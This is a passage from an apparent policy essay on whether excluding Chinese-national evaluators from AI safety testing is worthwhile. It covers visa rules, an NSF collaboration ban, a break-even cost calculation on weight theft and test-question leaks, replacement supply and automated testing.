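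The evidence that staff avoid sensitive work is also indirect. Some of the university scientists whom Lee and Li surveyed had avoided topics that might attract attention, but evaluators have already chosen a sensitive job. People frightened enough to avoid such work probably never applied, so a survey of current evaluators would miss them and underestimate the problem. A company could learn more by checking whether Chinese-origin staff elsewhere in the business are less likely than their colleagues to ask for transfers to the testing team.

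The only evidence on departures from the United States concerns groups other than evaluators. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most of the Chinese-origin AI researchers they followed had stayed, but no one has followed evaluators in the same way.

Some contact with safety researchers in China continues. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of AI risks by experts from many countries, lists two senior advisers from Tsinghua University in Beijing and has UK AISI staff in its secretariat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists a writer from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. But reviewing published evidence together is much easier than testing models together, and these lists don't show whether joint testing has become rarer.

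New grant rules may discourage such contacts. In July 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that it would stop funding research with organisations on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees. Senior researchers on a grant could not hold posts at those organisations either. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the agency has since dropped some of its most controversial proposals, but that research organisations still expect the rest to discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

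The ban would not cover a Chinese university that is on none of the lists. If an American researcher dropped a safety project there anyway, to avoid the trouble of checking the lists, that would be a chilling effect. Some contact should still be limited. Researchers in both countries can usefully compare methods for testing a model's knowledge of viruses, but sharing the model's most dangerous answers would be reckless.

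### Lost to an employer or lost to the field

Suppose OpenAI turns away a Chinese virologist because she is on a work visa. If METR hires her to test models, only OpenAI has lost an evaluator. AI safety evaluation as a field loses her if she goes into drug discovery or takes a job making models more capable. Neither of those moves would show up in a count of people who left the country.

UK AISI's chemical and biological team requires five years' residence in Britain out of the last ten, so a virologist who had spent the past decade in California would not meet this requirement. UK AISI otherwise looks like another good destination, because it tests several companies' models before release and shares its findings with them.

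How much the field loses therefore depends on whether employers have different rules, as they do now. If Congress or the Commerce Department imposed one rule on all employers, an excluded evaluator would have few other places to work. The June order to Anthropic gives some idea of the effect, because it covered foreign persons "wherever located". On that wording, even a British official in London would have needed a licence to test the two models.

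### A break-even calculation

Keeping someone out of a job is worthwhile if

p × H > V

where p is the reduction in the chance of a theft, H is the harm the theft would do, and V is the value of the work lost.

Suppose an evaluator with access to a model's weights would stay for three years. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, and only the cost of employment has some support. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays experts who test its models in sensitive fields a salary in the mid- to upper-$200,000s, so the example assumes that employing the evaluator costs $300,000 a year. If the work is worth $1.3 million a year, each year without an evaluator costs a net $1 million.

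V is $250,000 if the employer finds an equally good replacement in three months, $1 million if finding one takes a year, and $3 million if the employer finds none during the three years. A theft of the weights costs $4 billion, as in the earlier example of a ban on Chinese nationals.

| Reduction in the chance of theft over three years | Expected harm avoided | Worthwhile if replaced in three months? | In a year? | Never replaced? |
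|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $40,000 | No | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $400,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ease of replacement affects whether exclusion is worthwhile only in the middle row. Exclusion breaks even if it reduces the probability of theft by 1 in 16,000 when a replacement takes three months, or by about 1 in 1,300 when there is no replacement. The threshold changes by a factor of 12 across the whole range of hiring assumptions, while the theft probabilities in the table differ by a factor of 100. There are too few known cases of theft to rule out any of the three probabilities.

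p is easy to overestimate. It should be the difference between the chance that the excluded person steals and the chance that the replacement does. Suppose that the chance of theft over three years is 1 in 2,500 for a Chinese national and 1 in 10,000 for the person hired instead. Exclusion then lowers the chance of theft by 3 in 10,000, which is worth $1.2 million, and pays off if the replacement arrives within about 14 months. If limits on copying already stop nine in ten thefts, the benefit falls to $120,000, and the replacement would have to arrive within about six weeks.

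The value of the work is nearly as uncertain. Salaries are a poor guide, because they show only that an employer thinks the work is worth at least what it pays, and an evaluator's work also protects people outside the company. If an evaluator lowered the annual chance of a release that did $100 billion of damage by 1 in 10,000, that alone would be worth $10 million a year. A three-month vacancy would then cost at least $2.5 million, and exclusion would have to reduce the chance of theft by more than 1 in 1,600 to be worthwhile.

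Supporters of exclusion stress the small chance of an enormous loss, but exclusion could also create that risk if it weakens a testing team and the team misses a danger.

The calculation also leaves out anyone discouraged by seeing a colleague excluded. If the employer lost a second evaluator of the same quality with each exclusion, V would double.

### Weights, answers and test questions

An evaluator who writes test questions may never need access to the model's weights. If the questions leaked, a developer could train a model to do well on them, and the team would have to write new ones. Suppose this would cost $20 million, again an invented figure. If finding a replacement took three months, excluding the evaluator would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a leak by more than 1 in 80. If it took a year, the threshold would be 1 in 20. Those are very high risks to attribute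 to one person's nationality.

Changing a job's access from weights to questions therefore changes the threshold by a factor of 200, far more than the ease of replacement does. An employer can decide what each job gives access to, even though it can't observe how likely an applicant is to steal.

The risk from people who read the model's answers is harder to judge. A working recipe for a biological weapon could do at least as much harm as stolen weights, but nationality is a poor guide to this danger. The Chinese government has its own experts and would probably learn little from such an answer. A small group without expertise would gain much more, and it could bribe or recruit an evaluator from any country. The export rules still restrict what a Chinese visa holder may read, but this legal reason for exclusion doesn't show that the person is a greater risk.

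The researcher in OpenAI's restricted job would design evaluations, build the datasets and graders, and produce the final reports. A restriction that may be necessary for only one of those tasks therefore excluded people from all of them. Dividing the job would open most of it to visa holders, though it might somewhat reduce the quality of the tests.

### Few posts, possible replacements and automated tests

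Exclusion probably causes only a small loss to the AI workforce as a whole, because so few people do weapons-related testing. A supporter of exclusion could make this point while accepting most of the argument above. But the loss can matter more to a small team, such as a team of six whose only virologist is excluded.

Replacements may also be easier to find than evaluators think. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the technical safety workforce doubled between 2022 and 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* traces only 150 of 954 safety papers in 2026 to the safety organisations and funders it tracks, so many other researchers already do some safety work. Evaluation teams could recruit from this group, although research on topics such as making chatbots polite does little to prepare someone to judge a virology protocol.

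The evidence of a shortage is weaker than it looks. CAISI advertised its hacking post and a post testing biological AI models under a procedure for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates". That wording explains why the agency is allowed to hire faster than usual, and it describes whole occupations rather than these particular posts. CAISI may also have made hiring harder for itself by offering lower pay. Its research scientist post paid at most $195,200, while Cyber Daily reports that OpenAI offered up to $455,000 for its biological and chemical job. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* names talent rather than money as the main constraint on AI safety, but it stresses the need for experienced people who can start and run organisations.

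AI systems also now do part of the testing. UK AISI's chemical and biological team builds automated methods to draw out and measure a model's abilities. If a company can automate the questioning and most of the grading, it needs fewer evaluators and loses less by turning one away. But automation also weakens the case for turning people away, because a Chinese national can help build the system without reading the answers it collects. Someone still has to check the automatic grades against an expert's judgement, and that person will need to read some of the most dangerous answers.
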